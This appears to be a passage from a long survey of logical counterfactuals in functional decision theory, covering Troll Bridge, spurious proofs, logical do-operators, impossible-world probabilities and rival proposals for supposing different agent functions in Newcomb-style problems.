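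The agent also proves that staying is worth 0, so it stays. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it should at most be unsure. The agent reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski does not object to the choice to stay. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that requires proof can't establish that the bridge is safe.

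In a version with probabilities, the choice itself looks wrong. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is another form of the chicken rule. If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise, it chooses the act with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

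Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent then expects crossing to be worse than staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent stays. It would stay even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing gained it 10, because it assigns probability 1 to an explosion if it crosses. Demski adds that a learning agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then stop when it discovered the proof.

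He calls the result a catch-22. Without some form of the chicken rule, spurious proofs can lead the agent to take the $5, but with the rule, the agent can prove that crossing is disastrous, because only the rule would make it cross.

### Which truth to give up

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One said it reasons roughly that if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Another reader thought that an onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion, but that the agent itself should consider only the effects of crossing.

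The onlooker reads a supposition in the "turns out" sense, like someone who infers from a calculator's display that the calculator is faulty. Demski likewise compares the proof-based agent to an evidential decision theorist, because both treat an act as an observation.

Demski gives the example of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that she should therefore avoid the move. Demski eventually conceded that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish, but he maintained that this expectation can't be the only reason for thinking the move foolish. The probabilistic agent at the bridge seems to make this mistake, since it has no other reason to be certain of an explosion.

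Slepnev says that nobody can state exactly what separates "silly" implications from "serious" ones. His readers suggested calling an implication silly if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its if-clause. But altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others might make this test give the wrong result. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the original mathematical form of Troll Bridge as an objection to a similar proposal by Garrabrant. In Troll Bridge, there is a proof that the act implies the bad payoff, but intuitively that payoff is not what would happen if the agent performed the act.

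In the logical version of Troll Bridge, the agent does not cross and PA is presumably consistent. If we suppose that the agent crosses, the payoff depends on what else we hold fixed:

| Held fixed | Given up | Payoff for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program determines its act | PA is consistent | −10 |
| PA is consistent | The agent's program determines its act | 10 |
| Both | Nothing | Every payoff follows |

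The proof-based agent gets the answer in the first row because PA can verify what the agent's program does but can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can use only the first fact as a premise. Nobody judged that the consistency of PA should change with the agent's act. If the agent had the consistency of PA as an extra axiom and the troll still checked only PA, the agent could prove that the bridge was safe, and it would cross. The troll could then stop it by checking the stronger set of axioms instead. What the agent holds fixed therefore depends on which axioms it happens to use.

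An intervention that sets the agent's output to "cross" gives the second row, as long as the graph has no arrow from the output to the consistency of PA. But whoever draws the graph has to decide to leave that arrow out, and that decision doesn't follow from any proof in PA.

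## Probabilities and direction of dependence among mathematical facts

To leave an arrow out of a causal graph, a modeler has to know which mathematical facts depend on which, and a proof alone does not show this. For example, 6 divides the product of any three consecutive positive whole numbers because at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3. But one can also argue in the other direction. If 6 divides the product, then so do 2 and 3, and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, so one of the three numbers is even and one is a multiple of 3. Each fact implies the other, but an intervention needs a direction, because it changes what depends on a fact and leaves alone what the fact depends on.

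### Explanations and definitions

One might use explanation to determine the direction of dependence. The factors of the three numbers seem to explain why 6 divides their product, and not the reverse. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) extend their theory to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. On their account, as Kasirzadeh reports it, someone who supposes a theorem false should hold fixed as many general upstream principles as possible and let the downstream facts change.

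Suppose that three consecutive numbers need not include an even one, and that 503, 504 and 505 are all odd. Baron and colleagues keep the principle that a product is even only if one of its factors is even. The product of the three numbers would therefore be odd, and 6 would not divide it.

Kasirzadeh replies that this division does not prevent contradictions. Her derivation of 12 = 13 from the altered product of 2 and 6 needs only the numbers 2, 3, 4, 12 and 13. Because 2, 3 and 4 come first in the definition of the natural numbers, she counts them as upstream, and the contradiction still arises.

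However, her derivation also assumes that the grouping of factors makes no difference, and the altered multiplication breaks that law. The harder problem is where to place the law. If we hold it fixed as a general principle, 2 × 6 can't become 13. But mathematicians prove the law from the same rules that make 2 × 6 equal 12, so we could also place both downstream of those rules and let both fail. Kasirzadeh assumes only for the sake of argument that some procedure sorts facts into upstream and downstream, and that procedure would have to handle cases like this one.

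Definitions offer a more definite direction of dependence. Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, asks why the set of all pairs of natural numbers is countable. A set is countable if its members can be matched one-to-one with some or all of the natural numbers. The natural numbers are therefore trivially countable, and matching the pairs with them explains why the pairs are countable too. No mathematician would explain the countability of the natural numbers by matching them with the pairs, although that argument is just as valid. But mathematicians could have defined a countable set as one whose members can be matched one-to-one with some or all of the pairs. That definition would apply to exactly the same sets but reverse the explanation.

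Gijsbers uses such asymmetries to define a "quasi-intervention". One holds fixed the links that the definitions create, varies a mathematical object or property, and works out what must change in whatever depends on it. For example, one can vary the Peano axioms and ask what set of numbers would satisfy the new ones. Gijsbers holds that mathematical objects can't have properties other than their own, so one considers a different object instead of imagining the same one changed. In the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, the first and last terms add up to n + 1, and so do the second and the second-last, which makes the total n(n + 1)/2. To see how the total depends on these pairs, one can look at the sum of the first n odd numbers, where each pair adds up to 2n and the total is therefore n².

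An intervention on a mathematical fact still requires specifying what stays fixed. Gijsbers asks what would happen to the area of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 if one side became 2. If the angles stay the same, every side becomes 2 and the area rises from √3/4 to √3. If the other two sides keep their length, the triangle collapses into a line and its area is zero.

If the arrows followed definitions in Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's function would be downstream of the function's definition, and so would the output of any program that explicitly calls the function. But definitions give no reason to draw an arrow to a rewritten program that never mentions the function, so they help least with the predictors that were already hardest to place in the graph.

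Gijsbers accepts that the direction of dependence reflects mathematicians' choices rather than mathematics itself, and argues that some ordinary explanations are subjective in the same way. This subjectivity may be harmless when people who share a set of definitions explain theorems to one another. It is harder to accept in a decision, where two agents with equivalent definitions could draw opposite arrows and so expect different amounts of money in the same box.

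The problem also arises outside mathematics. *Facing asymmetry* (2021) describes it for explanations in general, which typically run in one direction, although not all counterfactuals do. In *Quasi-Interventionism*, Millson, Khalifa and Doble offer only necessary conditions on explanation. Such conditions could rule out a proposed arrow but could not establish one.

### The question someone is asking

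Perhaps no single order is right, and the direction depends on the question. A bet about a proof shows why this is tempting. Let the agent be a program that always finishes running, and let P be the statement that PA proves she takes bet 2. She has these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

Bet 1 pays 9 more than bet 2 whether or not P is true. But PA can prove what any program that finishes does, so if PA proves only truths, P is true exactly when she takes bet 2. She can therefore only lose 1 with bet 1 or win 1 with bet 2.

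A functional decision theorist could defend either choice. Causal decision theorists treat the past and the laws of nature as outside the agent's control, and nothing seems further upstream than the axioms of arithmetic. If what the axioms prove is also upstream, she should take bet 1. She could instead hold that the axioms are upstream but that what they prove about a particular program depends on what that program does. P is then downstream of her output, and she should take bet 2.

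One response is that the same altered fact can have different consequences depending on what we treat as the source of the change. If we ask how PA's theorems would differ if she chose differently, her output changes and P changes as a result. The change starts with P, and her output depends on it, if we instead ask what she would do if PA proved something else about her. People seem to read thought experiments this way, inferring from the story what is supposed to vary.

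A theory with such flexible arrows would not necessarily allow every recommendation, since a vague rule can still exclude most answers, and a designer could give an agent standards for constructing suppositions as she needs them. But the two sides in the bet are already asking the same question, what the agent would win if her function returned "bet 1", and that question does not determine where to put P.

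### Conditional independence and logical uncertainty

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post about making functional decision theory precise enough to apply, gets the direction of dependence from probabilities instead. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once one knows the third variable's value. A causal graph implies a pattern of these independencies, which researchers use to infer arrows from data. The post proposes doing the same for logical facts.

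Three facts about an odd number illustrate how this could work: whether it is prime, whether it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and whether it is the sum of two squares. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares if and only if its remainder is 1. Some non-primes with that remainder are also sums of two squares, such as 25, but others are not, such as 33.

Someone who knows only that a number is odd should treat whether it is prime and its remainder when divided by 4 as roughly independent, because odd primes divide about evenly between remainders 1 and 3. If she then learns that the number is not the sum of two squares, the two facts become dependent, because the number can be prime only if its remainder is 3. When two variables are independent until a third is known, this suggests arrows from both of them to the third. If the arrows ran from whether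 the number is a sum of two squares to the other two facts, those two facts would normally be dependent at first and independent once she knew whether it was such a sum.

With only two variables, the probabilities don't determine the arrow's direction, since either direction fits them. *Operationalizing FDT* notes that different graphs can share all their independencies but behave differently under intervention. Its author expects real graphs to be rich enough that some further variable usually reveals a wrong arrow, but for mathematics this is only a hope. The choice of variables can also reverse an arrow, as it did when "match" replaced HDL in the cholesterol example.

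The method fails for facts that the agent already knows. If Pr(A) = 1, then for any B, Pr(A and B) = Pr(B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B), so A is independent of everything. For example, the number 4,373 is prime, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and equals 62² + 23². Someone certain of all three facts finds no correlations among them. To find any, she needs logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth value logic or mathematics already settles.

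Halpern represents such uncertainty by assigning probabilities to causal models, including models where 4,373 is not prime. The agent knows that 4,373 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so if it is prime, it is the sum of two squares. If it isn't prime, she doesn't know whether it is the sum of two squares. Suppose she thinks it is 50% likely to be prime, and 50% likely to be the sum of two squares if it is not prime. The probability that it is the sum of two squares is then 75%, and rises to 100% if she learns that it is prime.

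Halpern says the right set of models depends on which agent's beliefs one wants to represent. He writes the equations himself, each encoding a step in a proof, so his method assumes a direction of dependence rather than discovering one.

A logical inductor could supply the probabilities for a much wider range of statements. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. The probabilities work like prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm can therefore give a distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being 7 long before it can calculate the digit.

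*Operationalizing FDT* suggests using the inductor's steps as a timeline. To examine how a known fact depends on others, one would go back to a step at which the inductor was still uncertain about it. But this discards everything the inductor has learned since, including facts upstream of the one in question. The order of learning also doesn't have to match the order of dependence. If the predictor's program is much quicker to run than the agent's, the inductor may learn the prediction before it learns the output. One then has to choose a step at which both were uncertain, and the correlations may differ between steps.

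### A do-operator for logical facts

Once the agent has a graph, she needs a rule for setting one of its nodes. An ordinary intervention cuts the node's incoming links, and she could also forget the values of everything downstream. For physical causes, forgetting changes nothing, because everything downstream of her act is in the future and she hasn't observed it yet. But she may already have observed things downstream of a mathematical fact, so forgetting them can matter.

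This happens in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. An agent is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Being rescued is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. They have now arrived, and she has to decide whether to pay.

Her being in town is downstream of what her algorithm returns, because the driver based his prediction on it. *Operationalizing FDT* considers four rules for setting the node "my algorithm pays", with these results:

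| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave incoming links | Refuses to pay | Pays |

Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time. If the agent keeps the observation that she is in town, paying leaves her with 999 and refusing leaves her with 1,000, so she refuses. If she forgets it, an algorithm that pays has an expected value of 0.99 × 999, or about 989, while one that refuses has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, because the driver would probably have left her in the desert. The rule in the lower left is evidential decision theory.

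Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which forgetting has a less attractive consequence. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children. He knows that he exists, but because his existence depends on what the theory recommends, the forgetting rule requires him to set this knowledge aside. Anyone who relies on the forgetting rule to conclude that the hitchhiker should pay has to accept the man's decision too, or find a relevant difference between the cases.

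The agent forgets only facts that depend on her algorithm. Suppose someone asks her for $100 because a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay if it was odd. The digit does not depend on her algorithm, so she doesn't forget it, and she refuses to pay. *Operationalizing FDT* notes that she would pay in such cases only if she also followed commitments that she would have wanted to make before learning the fact.

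Whether to cut the incoming links matters in a different example. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of her death. If she leaves the incoming links in place, burning the money is evidence that she will live, so she burns it, whereas if she cuts them, she keeps it. The post's author is unsure which rule is better, and also doubts that anyone could find such a proof unless the burning were upstream of the death.

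The full proposal also forbids the agent to update on any observation, to prevent a kind of double counting that can arise in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. On one view, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. If she also credits each bet with the result of the identical bet she makes on the other waking, she counts the second waking twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

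The ban makes part of the operator redundant. An agent who never updated on seeing the town has no such observation to forget, so forgetting matters only for facts she has proved. Since she may still update on logical arguments, she has to treat a sum she works out herself differently from one she reads off a calculator. The author calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" but knows of no better one.

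### Shared steps in proofs and arguments

The agent starts with a graph based on an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then revises it until it fits the conditional independencies in her probabilities. If she already knows too much for this check to work, she could return to an earlier state of knowledge. *Operationalizing FDT* offers an alternative based on how much the reasons for two facts have in common.

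The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(X) of a string X is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings share information if they can be described more briefly together than separately, so that K(X, Y) < K(X) + K(Y). Similarly, two theorems are dependent if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. Since people are often confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, the author would extend this to heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely but don't prove it.

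This measure works even when the agent knows every fact involved. It would connect 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336 with 1,048 + 6,288 = 7,336, because once one has proved either, the other follows in one step from the commutativity of addition. But the measure is symmetric, so the direction of dependence still has to come from patterns among three or more facts. The measure may also depend on the choice of axioms, since a long proof in one system can be a single step in another. The author has not yet checked whether the resulting graphs match intuition.

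A reader of the post objected that the measure leaves out negative dependence. Learning A can make B less probable, but having a proof of A never makes B harder to prove. Drawing arrows requires only knowing whether two facts are dependent, so the omission isn't a serious problem there. It matters more when the agent calculates expected values, because she needs to know whether an output of "two boxes" makes a full box more or less likely, and by how much. Shared proofs don't provide those probabilities. Even with the whole graph, she has to forget which output her function returns while remembering how the prediction depends on it, and the author has no specific proposal for doing this.

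*Algorithmic Causal Structure Emerging Through Compression* applies a related idea to ordinary data, deriving causal structure by trying to compress data from several environments. Arithmetic is the same in every environment, so there is no similar variation to use.

The measure can help with Schwarz's question of whether we could hold fixed what the agent's function returns in one decision problem if it returned a different act in another. If we couldn't, Schwarz says, functional decision theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Proofs of the two outputs would share many steps, because both start from the function's definition, so the measure would count the outputs as dependent. If the definition is upstream of both outputs and accounts for everything they share, an agent who cuts incoming links can change one output and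 keep the other. An agent who leaves the links in place can't, so she faces Schwarz's problem.

### Whether the probabilities still obey the axioms

Schwarz also doubts that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood still has probabilities in the strict sense. Let H be the false statement that her function returns "two boxes"; it actually returns "one box". Let Pr* be her probabilities when she supposes H.

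1. Pr*(H) = 1, because she is supposing H.
2. She remains certain of elementary mathematics, such as the Peano axioms. If she gave that up, she might no longer be sure that 0 and 1 are different.
3. These axioms logically imply that H is false. A statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so Pr*(not H) = 1.
4. But the laws of probability require Pr*(not H) = 1 − Pr*(H) = 0.

This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce to their theory. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on rational preference and belief, and it assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something.

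Kocurek discusses a shorter version of the objection, in which an agent supposes "A and not A". Both A and "not A" then have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. He answers that the objection confuses two meanings of "not". The theorist who states the laws of probability uses the classical "not", so "not A" is true exactly when A is not true. The agent may use "not" differently in her own thinking, as an intuitionist does.

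Suppose the only world she considers is an impossible one, where A and her own "not A" are both true. That world has probability 1, so both statements do too. The theorist's "not A" covers only worlds where A is not true, and there are none, so its probability is 0. The probabilities of the theorist's "A" and "not A" therefore still add up to 1, and no law of probability fails. This fits Kocurek's wider view that such suppositions shift the interpretation of words.

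The reply shows that assigning probabilities to impossible worlds is not incoherent. It also applies to Schwarz's original argument, though less simply, because "Her function returns 'two boxes'" does not contradict itself and the trouble in step 3 comes from a long derivation. The axioms and H are both true at some impossible world, where either her "not H" is also true or some step of the derivation fails. So she may have to reinterpret not only "not" but also "every", "if" or the terms of arithmetic.

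Halpern's models avoid the conflict more simply. His variables represent whether 4,373 is prime, but not the axioms that imply it is. An agent can therefore assign a positive probability to a model where it isn't prime, and then condition on that model without breaking any law. But she can't express why the supposition is impossible.

Kocurek's distinction is not yet enough to defend the claim about Joyce's theorem. To calculate an expected value, an agent has to divide the possibilities into mutually exclusive states. If she used her own "not" to divide them into "the box is full" and "the box is not full", both could have probability 1, and she would count both payoffs in full, so she has to use the theorist's "not". A designer could make an artificial agent do this, but someone would still have to show that conditions like Joyce's make sense for preferences about impossible worlds.

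The laws of probability also don't determine which probabilities she should have. One agent could be certain that the opaque box would be empty if her function returned "two boxes", and another could be certain that it would be full, without either violating those laws. Kocurek says it would be more satisfying to have an account of how agents should assess these probabilities, and that which interpretations are reasonable depends on context.

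## Whether decision theory can use a possible supposition instead

The laws of probability give an agent little guidance about impossible suppositions, so she might prefer to avoid them. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's work for a philosophy journal, asked why functional decision theory needs such suppositions. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This supposition contradicts no mathematical fact, since some possible agents choose A. She could then keep every theorem, and her probabilities would still obey the usual laws.

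Those possible agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz does not see why that would matter. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is certain that she follows the theory, and hold this fixed whatever she supposes, without explaining why.

### Two readings of "the agent's decision function"

Kocurek makes the suggestion more precise by distinguishing two readings of a phrase such as "the function this calculator computes", where that function is actually addition. Suppose someone asks what the calculator would display if that function gave 7,337 for 6,288 and 1,048. On the fixed reading, the phrase names addition, so the question is about a false sum. On the flexible reading, the phrase names whichever function the calculator computes in the imagined situation, so the question is about a calculator that engineers could have built to compute something other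 than addition.

The same applies to the agent. Let f be the function she actually has, which returns "one box", and let g be a function that returns "two boxes". On the fixed reading, she supposes that f returns "two boxes", which is impossible. On the flexible reading, she supposes that she has g instead of f, and both functions keep their actual outputs.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the fixed reading. Kocurek thinks this reading is irrelevant to most people because they don't know which function their reasoning computes. If someone is unsure whether her reasoning computes f or g, asking what would happen if f had a different output doesn't help her much. The flexible reading takes her uncertainty into account.

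The two readings lead to the same calculation only under a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. The agent must be certain that she would still have the function she actually has, whether she supposes that f returned another act or that her function did, whichever function that was. If she meets this condition, she can't escape the impossible supposition by switching readings:

1. Suppose that her function, whichever it is, returns "two boxes". She is certain that it is f, so she is certain that f returns "two boxes".
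2. Suppose instead that f returns "two boxes". She is certain that she has f, so she is certain that her function returns "two boxes".
3. Each supposition makes her certain of the other. Kocurek assumes that two suppositions related in this way give the same probabilities for everything else.

He thinks people rarely meet the condition. An exception might be someone who has learned her decision function through years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and Kocurek points out that researchers first developed functional decision theory with such agents in mind.

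However, knowing one's own code does not seem to be enough. Someone who knows that John wore a green jacket does not conclude that the green jacket would have been blue if he had worn a blue one. Likewise, a program that has read its code can suppose that it had different code. The devoted decision theorist is a better example, because her certainty extends to situations where her theory recommends something else.

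Counterfactual Robustness also conflicts with Berto and colleagues' theory of impossible worlds, in which a possible supposition never leads to an impossible world. The agent could have had g, so it is possible that her function returns "two boxes". Under Counterfactual Robustness, supposing this leads to a situation where f returns "two boxes", which is impossible. Kocurek notes that the condition violates a similar principle of Nolan's. Anyone who accepts such a principle can use the flexible reading for every agent, including a program that knows its own code.

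### What the predictor would have modelled

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar replacement and rejected it. In their variant, FDT′, the agent goes through a list of functions, asks how much she would get if she used each one instead of her own, and imitates the best. Her actual function, d, carries out this search and is not on the list. They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts what d returns. To make the prediction match the act, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts d treats it as if it behaved like the other function, "and then we are right back to where we started".

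Whether this objection succeeds depends on why the predictor modelled d. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain before filling the box. If the agent had had a different function, the scan would have revealed that function, and the predictor would have worked out its output instead. A causal model can represent this with a variable for which function the agent has, and arrows from that variable to Act and Prediction. This gives the same expected payoffs as functional decision theory without supposing anything false about any function. Even if the predictor relied on a mathematician's proof about the agent's function, no theorem has to change, because if the agent had had a different function, the predictor would have needed a proof about that function instead.

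This variable is much like the agent's disposition in the original model of Newcomb's problem. The agent has to suppose that she already had the other function when the predictor scanned her. If she had acquired it afterwards, the prediction would have been the same, and taking both boxes would have been worth $1,000 more than taking one. A causal decision theorist will ask why the agent should care about a past she can no longer change, and making the supposition possible does not answer that question.

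Schwarz makes the same complaint about a blackmail case. Someone can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a ruinous secret from coming out. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, so people who refuse rarely receive a threat, and functional decision theory tells the victim to refuse. Schwarz replies that she has already received the threat, so she cannot choose to avoid it. His suggestion is about what functional decision theorists should suppose, and he still thinks their verdicts are wrong.

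The objection to FDT′ is stronger if the predictor has a copy of the original code. Imagine that a manufacturer installs the same program in many robots and sells a copy to the predictor, who runs it without examining the robot that will choose. If a technician had given this one robot another program, the predictor's copy would not have changed. Supposing that the robot has a different program therefore does not change the prediction, so the robot should take both boxes.

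Supposing that the manufacturer had designed a different program would change the robot and the predictor's copy together. This supposition traces a difference in the program back to its cause, and the same method gives the wrong result in Yudkowsky and Soares's smoking case. In that case, a lesion causes cancer and also determines which function the agent has. If the agent imagines having a different function and traces that difference back to its cause, she supposes that she has no lesion, and she decides not to smoke. The two cases have the same causal structure, because the manufacturer's design influences both the robot's program and the prediction, much as the lesion influences both the agent's function and her health.

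Functional decision theorists want to take one box whatever the predictor's method, and also to smoke. Only one of these three suppositions gives them everything they want:

| Supposition | Predictor scanned the agent | Predictor bought a copy | Smoking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent has another function | One box | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The cause of her function was different | One box | One box | Don't smoke |
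| Everything that runs her function runs another one instead | One box | One box | Smoke |

Kocurek says that the flexible reading still recommends one-boxing and smoking. This is right if the predictor would have noticed that the agent had a different function. If the predictor instead runs a copy it bought, the agent has to change the function everywhere it runs, as in the bottom row.

It is also possible for both machines to have run a different program, and we can suppose this even if their programs have no common cause. Suppose a robot plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical robot that aliens designed independently at the other end of the universe. If we change only the first robot's program, the other robot's act stays the same, so defecting gives the first robot a better outcome. Cooperating gives it a better outcome if we change both programs, because the two acts then change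 together.

So Yudkowsky and Soares are mistaken if they mean that the impossible supposition has to return. We can imagine another function in place of d, so we don't need to imagine d itself behaving differently. But they are right that the agent still has to know which predictors to change along with herself. This is easy for an exact copy, but for near-copies and predictors who reason about her indirectly, it is as hard as in a graph with a mathematical node.

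It is also not obvious that she should always change the function everywhere. In Schwarz's example, the man deciding whether to have children can remain childless if he supposes that only he is different, because his father's choice stays the same. If he also changes his father's function, he must again have children in order to exist. Someone who wants to change the alien robot but not the father needs to explain why the two cases differ.

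### Which other agent to imagine

Many functions return "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem, and they can differ in every other situation. An agent who supposes that she has one of them must therefore decide how differently she would act in other situations. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) gives an example where this affects the payoff. In "Newcomb's Revenge", an agent again chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has tried to detect what she would do in the original problem. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the demon concluded that she would take both boxes there, and is empty otherwise.

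Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with $1,000, while those who would take both usually leave with $1,001,000. If the demon is right 99% of the time, two-boxers can expect $980,000 more than one-boxers in Newcomb's Revenge, and $979,000 less in the original problem. Someone who will face exactly one of the two problems should therefore expect to do better as a one-boxer only if she thinks the original is at least slightly more likely.

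Schwarz uses the example against the claim that one-boxers do better in general. It matters to anyone who defends one-boxing by saying that one-boxers are a successful kind of agent, because their success depends on which problems they meet. It doesn't affect an agent who already faces Newcomb's problem and supposes that she differs only in what she does there. One reader answered that everyday life often rewards trustworthy people, and that demons who punish them are rare. Schwarz replied that real people care about integrity, reputation and one another, so situations that look like Newcomb's problem when we count only money may not resemble it once we count everything they value.

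### Letting the code depend on the policy

Another proposal is for agents that have read their own source code. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A, does X, and then wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. A policy specifies an act for each thing the robot might observe. Program A does not match a policy of doing Y after reading "A", so a robot with that policy would have had some other code, say B, and would have read "B" instead. On this proposal, the robot supposes a different policy and holds fixed what every program returns, but lets its own code and what it read about that code change.

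This supposition also blocks the spurious proof in the choice between $5 and $10. That proof uses the agent's actual program to show that it takes the $5. An agent that supposes it takes the $10 also supposes that it has a different program, so the proof no longer applies.

The proposal requires changes to the past. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written something else, which might have required a different random event, initial state of the universe or even law of physics. The imagined world may then be a poor guide to the real one. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two paths and has learned that the left one yields 10 and the right one 5. It then considers what would happen if it went right. Programs that go right despite this experience might exist mainly in unusual worlds where the right path yields 100. The robot would then go right because of a reward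 it cannot get.

A defender can reply that the fixed reading is even stranger, because it requires a program that always chooses the best path and yet chooses the worse one. It is easier to imagine that the robot was not built to choose the best path. One could also keep the imagined world close to the real one by supposing that the code is A with an added instruction to go right in this situation. But some environments might react to the added instruction itself, much as the troll reacts to an agent's reason for crossing the bridge.

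Another option is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. On this view, while the agent is still uncertain what she will do, she treats each act as something she may turn out to do and works out what follows from it together with everything else she knows. She doesn't suppose anything contrary to fact. The agents that search for proofs already reason in roughly this way, so the view has the same difficulties with spurious proofs and Troll Bridge.

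It also makes her choice hard for others to assess. Suppose an onlooker with a faster computer has already worked out that she will take one box. For the onlooker, "if she takes both boxes, the payoff is X" is true whatever X is, so he can't use such statements to say whether taking both would have been a mistake. Conditional probabilities might help if we treat them as basic instead of defining Pr(B | A) as Pr(A and B) divided by Pr(A), because they could then have values even when A has probability 0. But the onlooker would still need some reason to choose one value over another.

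### Forgetting part of what one knows

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong suggests that an agent who knows too much to have a real choice should set some of her knowledge aside. He illustrates this with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor never errs. An agent who sees $1,000,000 can infer that she will take one box, so only one act fits what she knows. Leong would have her forget that the box is full and which act she will perform, but hold fixed the rest of the problem, including the predictor's reliability. Two consistent histories remain. In the first, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the second, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. She prefers the first.

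Defining this problem requires saying what the predictor would conclude about a two-boxer who saw a full box, although no two-boxer ever sees one. Leong answers that the predictor gives the agent's program an input representing a full box. A program can respond to such an input even if it could never receive it in reality.

Leong's general method is to find a function that is similar to the agent's but returns the other act, and to replace hers with it in every process linked to her decision. This resembles changing the function wherever it runs, so it also requires knowing which processes are linked. Leong leaves open how similar the new function must be.

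In the choice between $5 and $10, the agent forgets that she always takes the best option. She considers every strategy of taking the $5 with probability p and the $10 otherwise. Each strategy is worth 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so she takes the $10.

An agent who forgets how she makes decisions runs into trouble when she has further choices to make. Suppose one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers will choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent who has forgotten that she prefers more money can't predict her later choice, so she can't say what either act is worth now. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover the choice of boxes and both possible later choices. The best one-boxing policy yields $1,002,000. The best policy overall is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000.

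The main drawback is that the agent's choice depends on what she forgets. For instance, if the predictor sometimes errs, an agent who remembers that the box is full can consistently imagine taking either one box or both. She would get $1,000,000 from one and $1,001,000 from both, so she takes both. If she forgets that the box is full, she takes one. The logical do-operator raises a similar question about which observations to forget.

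In the discussion of Leong's post, Demski objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it barely reduces the original problem. He also wanted an account of how an agent can judge its own options, whereas Leong begins with an outside observer who assesses the agent. Leong replied that it is easier to understand the outside view first. He conceded that his method needs a criterion for what to forget. But he argued that it would at least compare consistent situations, whose importance should be easier to explain than that of contradictory ones.

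### Discarding the contradictory suppositions

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* keeps the impossible suppositions and tries to use their contradictions. Suppose that functional decision theory in fact recommends one-boxing. If we keep all of mathematics fixed and add that the theory recommends two-boxing, we can prove anything, including 0 = 1. If we instead add that it recommends one-boxing, we can't prove 0 = 1, assuming that mathematics is consistent. So if we could find and discard every supposition that allows us to prove 0 = 1, only the theory's actual recommendation would be left.

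The post presents this as speculation that will probably fail. Functional decision theory has no formal system in which to look for the proofs, and failing to find a proof of 0 = 1 does not show that none exists. The author hopes that the theory is narrow enough to make the check manageable.

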